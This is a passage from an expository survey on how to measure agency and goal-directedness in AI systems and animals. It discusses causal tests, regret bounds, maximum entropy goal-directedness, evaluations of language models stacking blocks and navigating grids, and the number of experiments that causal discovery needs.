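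The proof relies on the points at which an agent changes its decision. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients with hidden diseases $X$ and $Y$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that prescribing gains 3 if the patient has $Y$ and loses 1 otherwise, so the doctor should prescribe when the chance of $Y$ is above one quarter. In a simulation, an experimenter gives everybody in one population $X$ and does not intervene on $Y$. She mixes this population with a second one, from which she has removed $Y$, and tells the doctor the proportions. If the doctor starts to prescribe when the first population makes up half of the mixture, then half of the people with $X$ must have $Y$, since half of a half is a quarter. She then repeats the experiment, but removes $X$ from the first population instead of giving it to everybody. If the doctor now starts to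 prescribe only when that population makes up 83% of the mixture, the chance of $Y$ without $X$ is 30%. The experimenter has therefore learned that $X$ causes $Y$ without observing either disease.

A doctor with some regret changes policy less precisely. If she tolerates a loss of 0.1, one of the experimenter's estimates could fall anywhere from 45% to 56% and the other from 27% to 33%. These ranges don't overlap, so the influence of $X$ is still visible. If she tolerates a loss of 0.3, the ranges overlap, and the experimenter can no longer be sure that $X$ matters. The second theorem shows that this pattern is general. Errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to regret while regret is small, and the recovered graph may miss weak arrows. A third theorem shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

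Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which influenced the other. After an intervention, their simulated agent chose at random if the difference in expected utility between its two options was within its regret bound. With the bound set at 30% of the difference before the intervention, the algorithm recovered the correct structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with half for random guessing. This is encouraging evidence that the choices of imperfect agents reveal causal structure, but the problem was very small, the algorithm was given the utility function and the list of variables, and the test involved no trained system.

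The theorem requires low regret across a wide range of interventions, so good choices in a single environment are little help in grading agency, as the toy example shows. The set of interventions differs from the one in the test for terminal edges, because Richens and Everitt never change the utility function or interfere with the decision. The theorem doesn't cover the mouse on the ice, because the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but did not prove it.

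How the agent adapts matters too. An agent that knows only which intervention has occurred, and responds well without further training, must already have the causal information. A bandit program that relearns by trial and error in each new environment can also reach low regret in all of them. Its policies taken together then encode the causal model, but much of the information came from the new environments, and no single trained copy needs to contain the model.

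Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds that the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent represents the model internally, or in what form. The theorem also assumes unlimited exact queries to the policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if each query returned only one sampled action.

### Many goals in one environment

A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The agent observes the full state of its environment and receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ is now relative, meaning that it achieves every goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Actions may change the environment's state, so this result covers chains of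 consequences that the 2024 theorem excludes.

To extract what the agent knows, an experimenter offers it two incompatible ways to succeed and sees which it attempts. For example, a mouse could succeed either by reaching its chosen side at most $k$ times in 100 moves or by reaching it more than $k$ times. If it changes its preference when $k$ is about 75, the ice must carry it where it wants to go about 75% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

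$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.75$ and an agent that does half as well as possible, the bound is 0.27 when $n = 11$ and 0.09 when $n = 101$. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must encode the probability to within 0.06 if it can handle sequences of 1,001 sub-goals. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not encode the probability at all. A mouse that wants to be in the right-hand square after its next move will head right whether its chance of getting there is 60% or 75%.

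Such an agent can have frozen weights, because the goal is an input and the mapping from goals to actions never changes. Its competence across goals is therefore evidence of what it knows, but not evidence that it would pass the causal test for agency. The guarantee also assumes similar competence everywhere. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents perform unevenly, and gives separate guarantees for individual transitions between states. An agent may have an accurate model of one part of its environment and a poor model of the rest, which a single bound would hide.

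### Whether one number is enough

People already grade AI systems on a single scale, the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes about half the time. Levine reports that it had reached about sixteen hours on software tasks by May 2026, and describes it as a measure of agency that does not define a goal or a belief. It is useful for tracking what systems can do, but a system that solved the tasks with memorised routines would score the same as one that worked out what to do.

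Measuring adaptation with a single number raises a different problem, because the ranking of two systems can depend on how long the observer waits. When the cheese moves, the mouse that repeats successes settles into its new pattern after one trial but loses 0.12 of a piece of cheese per trial indefinitely. The mouse that follows its lifetime record, if it has already spent 1,000 trials on the original ice, loses 0.40 per trial for about another 1,000 trials and then nothing. Over the first 1,000 trials, the first mouse loses about 120 pieces and the second about 400, but over 10,000 trials the first loses about 1,200 and the second still only about 400.

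A frozen policy is an extreme version of the second mouse, since it never improves unless someone retrains it. Measuring its regret without retraining would grade what Everitt called proper agency, while allowing retraining would grade the policy together with its training process. Both measurements are reasonable, but neither result can be recovered from their average.

MacDermott and colleagues separate how quickly a system adapts from how well it adapts, which regret can measure. They also distinguish robustness, the range of environmental changes a system handles, from retargetability, the range of goals it can take on. The 2024 theorem is about robustness and its sequel is about retargetability. Their other dimensions include the number of options a system has, its influence on the world and the coherence of its goals. The Go program AlphaGo has more coherent goals than people but far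 fewer options. They ask whether a small set of independent dimensions might determine all the others, and suggest that such dimensions might at least set an upper limit on overall goal-directedness.

A list of scores can also leave out something essential, as the profile proposed in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) shows. The paper divides a system into a candidate agent and its surroundings, flips a single bit on one side and records what changes. The profile measures how far changes travel outward, how far they travel inward, and how well a change inside the candidate persists while the surroundings follow their undisturbed course.

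LuValle and colleagues then construct two controllers that must match a random bit. Each has a sensor and an actuator that each make errors 10% of the time, and a memory that makes errors 5% of the time. One controller is built to output the bit it remembers and the other to output the opposite. Their profiles are identical, at 0.53 bits for sensing, 0.71 for memory and 0.53 for action, but the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. They prove that a controller of this kind can beat chance only if information passes through every link. The profile therefore measures information flow that is necessary for success, but not whether the controller uses that information well. They conclude that their framework does not provide "a scalar verdict" on life or agency.

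Adding regret to the profile would separate the controllers, since the first has zero regret and the second has 0.576. These figures would swap if the task were to output the opposite bit. The profile is also limited as a measure of adaptation because the experimenter flips states but never changes a mechanism. Both controllers follow fixed rules, and neither would pass Kenton and colleagues' test. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow fixed update rules, have no task, yet 1,625 of the 2,000 pairs surveyed had a positive score for overall coupling.

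The causal test would give a more useful profile if it reported how much the rule changes, under which mechanism interventions, after how much learning, and with what regret. An experimenter can measure the first three just by observing the system's behaviour, but regret also requires a utility function. If the system's goal is unknown, the experimenter must first test which goal, if any, would predict its behaviour, as in maximum entropy goal-directedness.

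## Grading agency by how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can guess one and check how well it predicts what the system does. This suggests another way to grade agency, in which a system is more of an agent the better some goal predicts its behaviour. The method turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation, and the observer doesn't have to separate rules from ordinary variables or wait for the system to adapt.

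### Goals compared with mechanical rules

A prediction is only good or bad compared with another. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares predictions based on goals with predictions based on mechanical rules. It describes a "device" by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by what it optimises. Any system can be described either way. A falling stone could be described as wanting to reach the ground, but that doesn't explain its parabolic path, so Newton's laws predict its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

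Orseau and colleagues made the comparison with Bayes' rule. Let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and let $M_d$ be the same average over devices. An observer who starts with even odds concludes that

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

One experiment tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves each, which allows more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. An agent has one of only four goals, one for each balloon. Both may make mistakes. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each explanation gave to the triangle's path, so lower is better.

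| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The straight path favours the agent by more than 900 to one. Even the long detour is strong evidence of a goal, because few rules or accidents would lead to a balloon that is so hard to reach. The result in the fourth row depends on allowing agents to change goals. If every agent must keep a single goal, the agent's figure rises from 30.30 to 92.14 and the device becomes the better explanation. In the last row, the device gets a probability of 92% although it predicts almost nothing, because the observer considers only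 two explanations.

The result also depends on how the observer weighs complicated rules. Suppose she considers every possible program and thinks shorter ones more likely. A device can then contain a planner that works out the best route to a goal. Describing an agent as a device adds only the length of that planner to the description, however long she watches, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting running time against a program as well. But the time spent planning isn't counted against agent descriptions, so almost anything might then look like an agent, and they propose penalising goals more heavily to compensate. They call their definition relative because it depends on how the observer weighs these descriptions.

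Judged by Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, the comparison has two gaps. It uses only what the system did, so it can't detect accidental optimality. The adaptive mouse and the clockwork toy take the same path while the cheese is mostly on the right, so they get the same probability of being agents. The comparison also requires someone to specify the system, its inputs and its outputs in advance, whereas a test for decision nodes is supposed to identify which variables are an agent's outputs.

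### Goals compared with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) tests a goal's predictions of behaviour against pure chance instead of against devices. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies to any variable in a causal graph.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, this time without ice. It sees the cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and heads for it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The calculation has four steps:

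1. Choose the variable to treat as a decision and the utility it might serve. Here these are the mouse's move and the value of the cheese.
2. Find every expected utility that some policy could attain. These run from −1, for a mouse that always heads away, to 1, for a mouse that always heads for the cheese.
3. For each of these levels, find the least committed policy that attains it, which means the one with the highest entropy. It is as random as it can be while doing that well.
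4. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

The third step covers every level of competence because an agent may pursue a goal badly. For a single decision $d$ made in situation $s$, the least committed policies all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}.$$

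The number $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. At zero the policy is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy picks the best option more and more reliably. In general, with decisions $D$ that have $|D|$ options each, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

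where $\pi'$ ranges over the least committed policies.

For the mouse, the fourth step amounts to guessing how competent it is:

| Supposed chance of heading for the cheese | Average log probability of its moves | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 95% | −0.64 | 0.05 |
| 99% | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The best guess is the true one, with $\beta = \ln 2$, and the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would be perfectly predictable and would score $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two options. (The logarithms are natural, so this maximum is one bit.)

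MacDermott and colleagues proved several properties that such a score should have. It is zero for a mouse that moves at random, and zero for any utility that the decision can't affect. Doubling the utility or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a goal from behaviour, often uses the formula above with $\beta$ fixed at 1. For a mouse that always heads for the cheese, doubling every utility then improves the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, making the mouse seem more goal-directed even though its behaviour hasn't changed. MEG avoids this because $\beta$ halves when the utility doubles.

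A mouse that heads away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. Anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

### More decisions, higher scores

The maximum is the sum of $\ln |D|$ over all decisions, so it grows with the number of decisions. If the mouse makes ten independent choices and gets each right 80% of the time, it scores about 1.9 out of a possible 6.9. With eleven choices it scores 2.12, slightly more than the 2.08 it would score by making only three choices and always getting them right.

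MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random. The order is correct under that interpretation, because eleven fairly good choices are harder to explain by chance than three perfect ones, but it is odd for a grade of agency. Dividing MEG by its maximum would reverse the order, giving the first mouse 28% and the second 100%. However, choices that don't matter would then lower the score. A mouse that makes one perfect choice about the cheese and nine random choices that don't affect whether it gets the cheese would score only 10%.

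### When nobody knows the goal

A researcher may suspect that a recommender system is trying to influence its users but not know in which direction. She can choose some target variables, calculate MEG for every utility function of those variables, and keep the highest score. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect only three functions: one that favours getting the cheese, one that favours not getting it, and one that is indifferent. For a system that follows instructions, the targets have to include the instruction, because the outcome the system seeks depends on it.

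This version has a surprising consequence for means and ends. Suppose the decision $D$ can affect a target $T$ only through some variables $S$, so that once $S$ is known, $D$ carries no more information about $T$. MacDermott and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

In the game on the ice, the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the mouse's position. The mouse must therefore look at least as goal-directed towards the right-hand square as towards the cheese. If it always heads right, it scores 0.69 for both. MacDermott and colleagues call such means "pseudo-terminal goals" and consider them useful in practice, because a system that pursues something next week must also show signs of pursuing something tomorrow, so an observer needn't look arbitrarily far ahead. However, MEG doesn't reveal that the mouse wants the square only for the cheese, which Kenton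 and colleagues' cuts between variables are meant to show.

If any variable could be a target, the score would be useless, because every deterministic policy would get the maximum for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude actions from the targets, and they note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would teach us little.

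### Computing the score

For a system that makes a sequence of decisions and sees the full state of its environment each time, a simple algorithm finds the $\beta$ that maximises predictive gain. It starts with some $\beta$, works backwards from the last decision to find the corresponding least committed policy, and compares that policy's expected utility with the real policy's. It raises $\beta$ if the real policy does better and lowers $\beta$ if it does worse. The predictive gain has a single peak in $\beta$, so these adjustments lead to the maximum. If the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network at the same time as $\beta$. That search can get stuck on a mediocre utility function, so it gives only a lower bound. Both versions need to run policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour aren't enough.

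MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. The goal square gives 10 points, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. In one experiment they made the goal easier by extending it over more squares, and scored the optimal policy each time:

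| Length of the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying, so the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end. The score for an unknown goal stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of just those squares predicts its behaviour well. In the first row, the network missed the best goal it could have found, since its goal scored only 34.3 and the true reward, which is also a function of the agent's position, scores 37.8.

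In the other experiment, the agent moved at random for some fraction of its steps. With 10% random steps, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for an unknown goal. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 for the true reward seems far too large for an agent that still plays well nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that the least committed policies rarely make serious mistakes, while this agent errs next to the cliff as often as anywhere else. MEG therefore gives a low score to a system whose mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG assumes. All these experiments ran on a laptop, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that larger environments may be intractable.

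### Prediction and adaptation

On the original ice, the cheese is usually on the right, so heading right is the only optimal choice. The clockwork toy always heads right, so it gets the top score of 0.69, the same as the adaptive mouse. If someone moves the cheese to the left, the toy keeps heading right and still scores 0.69, now because it fails every time. A fixed policy can therefore get the top score in both environments without adapting.

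In an appendix comparing MEG with the adaptation test, MacDermott and colleagues admit that this is MEG's main drawback. They suggest that calculating the score under interventions might fix it, but leave that to later work. The mouse and the toy are simple enough to try it on. Suppose an experimenter uses four settings equally often: the original, one with the cheese moved, one with the ice reversed, and one with both changes. She treats the setting as something the animal can learn and looks for a single $\beta$ that predicts its choices in all four.

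| System and supposed goal | Original setting only | All four settings |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mouse, right-hand square | 0.69 | 0 |
| Toy, cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Toy, right-hand square | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse heads right in the first and last settings and left in the others, as the goal of getting the cheese predicts. The goal of reaching the right-hand square predicts the mouse's move in only two of the four settings, which is no better than chance. Neither goal does better than chance for the toy. Used this way, MEG distinguishes the mouse from the toy and the goal from the means. It also takes as much work as the adaptation test, because the experimenter has to choose the settings and wait for the mouse to learn each one.

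In the rest of the appendix, MacDermott and colleagues argue for MEG over the adaptation test. MEG gives a degree rather than a yes or no, and it comes with working code, whereas Kenton and colleagues proved theorems about an idealised procedure. MEG also adds the utility to the graph as a hypothesis about the system, while the adaptation test can only identify it among the variables already there. Their main objection is that the adaptation test's result depends on whether the graph includes mechanism variables. They draw the mouse and its cheese once with these extra variables and once without, and point out that the test finds an agent only in the first drawing, although they consider the two essentially the same model.

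That complaint is only partly fair. The drawings suggest different experiments. In the second, the mouse sees where the cheese is and reacts within the trial, which a frozen policy can do as well as a learning one. MEG gives both 0.69, so it does not capture a difference that matters to anyone who plans to change what the moves do. It also requires the modeller to propose the decisions and the targets. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the variable the system's goal depends on.

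### A team and its members

MEG has a clear advantage over counting agents by connected components because a modeller can calculate it for any sets of decisions, even overlapping ones. In the bakery example, the flour supplier can therefore treat Ada, Ben and the two together as three agents, each with its own grade. If the price of bread is equally often 1 and 3, and each baker independently makes the profitable choice 80% of the time, Ada scores 0.19 for her earnings, Ben scores 0.19 for his, and the two together score 0.39 for their total earnings.

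However, the joint score is the sum of the other two, and Ada's score would add to that of a stranger in another country in the same way. Conflicts of interest are more revealing. Suppose again that the price is 3 and smoke from Ada's oven costs Ben 2 whenever she bakes. If both bake, each scores 0.69 for the earnings from their own batches. For the total, Ada makes the wrong choice and Ben the right one, so no value of $\beta$ predicts the pair better than chance and the bakery scores 0. If a manager keeps Ada's oven off, the bakery scores 1.39, the maximum for two choices. Ada's own score becomes −0.69, where the negative sign marks doing worse than chance. The scores now describe a whole that pursues a goal at a member's expense, which no single game graph could do. They still don't determine how many agents there are, because MEG gives every set of decisions a number and has no threshold.

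### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections target MEG's definition. If a mouse's grid has no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. The same goes for a mouse next to a black hole that swallows it whichever way it turns. They conclude that the definition is too permissive because it makes any agent goal-directed towards things beyond its influence.

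These cases do little to undermine the measure. When every choice leads to the same utility, the least committed policy is the uniform one, and the gain over chance is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is zero when the cheese is missing, but reply in a footnote that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours do score equally, but a score of zero means that none of them is goal-directed.

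Their objection about granularity is much stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. If every piece in the experiment is yellow cheese that relieves hunger, all four goals predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter can separate two of them by offering yellow wax or a different food, but there are always finer distinctions she hasn't tested. MEG can rank the goals somebody has thought of, but ties are common.

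They also argue that the method breaks down once there are two mice. If both want the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy, so the reasoning becomes circular. Solving such games takes time that grows exponentially with the number of choices. This makes it hard to predict what two clever rivals would do in a new situation. Scoring one mouse in the present situation is easier, because the modeller can observe how the second mouse behaves and treat it as part of the surroundings, though the score then holds only while the second mouse keeps behaving that way.

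Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not settle what its goal is, because different internal states can implement the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be seeking cheese without representing cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and found that probes of the raw weights did no better than guessing at which task each had learned. This shows that a goal can be hard to read from weights, but these classifiers are very different from a system that plans. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with many agents.

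Their general conclusion is that a score describes the fit between a system and a model of it, which Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues had already largely accepted. The scores still aren't arbitrary, since everyone who uses the same options for the mouse, the same target and the same environment will calculate 0.19.

### Testing language models

A low score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

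$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. In an invented example, choosing two blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower, and the model would build an 18 cm tower if it used its abilities fully. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its score is two thirds.

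To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, they split a task into parts and tested each part alone. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure the blocks' heights as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. A separate test asked for the height of one block. From the errors in that test, they simulated how well the model would choose its two blocks if it measured every block as carefully as it had measured that one. The other tasks were to plan how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disturbances, and to do all of this without knowing the heights beforehand.

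In March and April 2025 they ran eight models from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku), OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built poor towers. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

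The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and largely the same in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it perform worse. To check whether long conversations explained the poor results, Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than on the whole task.

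"Not trying" is a loose description, because developers also train models to keep answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim instead of the one in the prompt. The score also doesn't measure adaptation, so a fixed script that measured every block a hundred times, both alone and as part of the larger task, would count as fully goal-directed. Newer models have since replaced all eight that were tested, and the tests covered only one toy environment. The reasoning models that Everitt and colleagues tried often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

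In a later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a reasoning model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard's critique among their reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its steps were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference.

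One variation tested by Arghal and colleagues resembles the cut that Kenton and colleagues use to tell means from ends. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its few non-optimal steps went towards it. A system that valued the key only as a means would have ignored it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who watched only the grids with doors could not detect this modest attraction to the key.

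Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The reconstruction identified about 70 to 75% of the squares correctly, and it usually put the goal near its true position but not exactly on it. On average, 58% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This would be a better way to separate ability from effort than testing subtasks, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A misplaced goal makes some wrong steps look right by chance, and overall the model's steps fitted the reconstructed grid slightly less well than the real one. Altering the model's activity one layer at a time, at the points where they had decoded the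 grid, didn't change its moves. Only intervening on all the layers at once did, so they have yet to show that the model uses the decoded grid to choose its moves.

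## Causal discovery with many noisy variables

Someone has to propose a goal before MEG can be calculated. Kenton and colleagues' procedure looks for decisions and goals by experiment alone, but it needs a very large number of experiments. In their proof, they also treat the result of every experiment as exact, whereas an experimenter with a real system has only samples. The critic who proposed the three fixed policies suspected that this would make the procedure fail, because his impression was that causal discovery doesn't work in practice with many variables and noisy data.

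### The number of comparisons

To test for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, the experimenter holds all the other variables at some setting and compares the distribution of $V$ for two values of $W$. Suppose there are $n$ variables with two values each. There are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, and the other variables have $2^{n-2}$ possible settings, so she may need

$$n(n-1) \times 2^{n-2}$$

comparisons.

| Variables | Ordered pairs | Settings of the others | Comparisons |
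|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 16 | 480 |
| 10 | 90 | 256 | 23,040 |
| 20 | 380 | 262,144 | 99,614,720 |
| 30 | 870 | 268,435,456 | about 234 billion |

Because $n$ includes the mechanisms, 20 variables make a system with only ten ordinary ones. The mouse on the ice already has six.

These figures are for the worst case. The experimenter can stop looking for an arrow once one setting reveals it, but she can rule an arrow out only by trying every setting, and in the mouse example 23 of the 30 possible arrows are absent. Comparisons can share data, so with 20 variables, about 10.5 million separate experiments supply all 100 million comparisons. But the figures also assume that each mechanism has only two values, which is very few. If a two-valued variable has three two-valued parents, its mechanism could be any of 256 deterministic functions, and the correctness proof assumes that the experimenter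 can impose each of them.

When a reader of Kenton and colleagues' online summary asked about the running time, Zachary Kenton said he had not considered it in detail but thought it would grow as $N^2$ for $N$ variables. There are roughly $N^2$ ordered pairs of variables, so this would be right if each pair took a single step, for instance because the experimenter already knew which setting of the other variables would reveal each arrow. For 20 variables it gives about 400 steps instead of 100 million. Kenton also said that faster algorithms exist for systems that meet extra assumptions.

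### Faster designs and feedback loops

One of these faster methods randomises many variables at once. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines proved in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first appeared in 2005) that $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough for $N$ variables, and that some graphs require that many.

With eight variables, for example, a researcher can label them with the three-digit binary numbers from 000 to 111. In each of three rounds, she randomises the variables that have a 1 in a particular digit. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some round randomises one of them and not the other. If the two remain associated whatever else she holds constant, the randomised one directly influences the other. If not, there may be no arrow, or the arrow may run the other way. A fourth round, in which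 she only observes, settles any remaining cases. For 16 variables, this approach takes 5 rounds, or 7 if she can randomise at most four variables at a time and 15 if she can randomise only one.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 100 million comparisons. Each of these experiments randomises up to half the variables, and the researcher then has to work out from the joint distribution which variables are independent given which others, which may take an enormous sample. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that she knows these independences exactly, that there are no hidden common causes and that there are no feedback loops. Leave-one-out discovery needs neither of the last two assumptions. If the researcher sets $W$, for instance, a hidden cause of both $W$ and $V$ can't make $V$ differ between her two settings.

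Kenton and colleagues suggest that a design like this could replace leave-one-out discovery for the ordinary variables, whose graph has no cycles. But mechanisms can form cycles, and the savings may disappear there. In *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models*, Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2022) consider a group of variables that all directly influence one another, except that one arrow, say from $X$ to $Y$, is missing. They prove that only an experiment that sets every variable in the group other than $Y$ can reveal that the arrow is missing.

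To see why, suppose the researcher also leaves a third member, $Z$, free. If she ignores $Z$, $X$ still affects $Y$ through $Z$. If she looks only at cases with the same value of $Z$, $X$ and $Y$ become associated because both are causes of $Z$. Either way, she sees an association whether or not the direct arrow exists.

In the worst case, therefore, she needs at least one experiment for each member of the largest feedback group, and each experiment must fix all the other members, as leave-one-out discovery does. If the pricing rules of 20 firms all respond directly to one another, the results of Mokhtarian and colleagues imply that she needs between 20 and 30 experiments, compared with 5 without feedback. In the job market example, the feedback group contains only the worker's rule and the firm's rule, so feedback adds few experiments. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian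 Cyclic Models* (2025) reports only a handful of studies on designing experiments for graphs with cycles.

For the mechanisms, Kenton and colleagues point to a 2018 method by Forré and Mooij. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), the method allows cycles and hidden common causes, and can combine data from several experiments. But methods that rely on conditional independences can't distinguish some feedback structures from one another.

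Oh, Han and Park (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback*, studied how much data a less ambitious aim requires. They consider linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, which a researcher observes without intervening. Her aim is to find out which variables belong to the same feedback group and which groups directly influence which others. If there are $p$ variables, the largest group has $s$ members and no group has more than $d$ direct causes outside it, the number of samples she needs in the worst case is at least proportional to

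$$s \log\frac{ep}{s} + d \log\frac{ep}{d}.$$

For $s = 5$ and $d = 3$, this expression is about 21 with 20 variables and 52 with 1,000, so having fifty times as many variables multiplies this minimum by only about 2.5. Oh and colleagues also give an algorithm whose data requirements grow in the same way under suitable conditions, although the number of candidate groups it examines grows much faster.

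This helps with finding the rough structure of a large system, but it isn't enough for labelling decisions. In the job market, such a method could find that the mechanism of the firm's profit influences the group made up of the two rules. It couldn't identify which of the two rules responds, and therefore whose goal the profit is. Each sample would also have to contain one measurement of every mechanism, and measuring a decision rule means waiting until the system has finished learning.

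### Waiting for the system to settle

Because a system has to relearn after every change to a mechanism, each of these interventions may cost thousands of trials instead of one.

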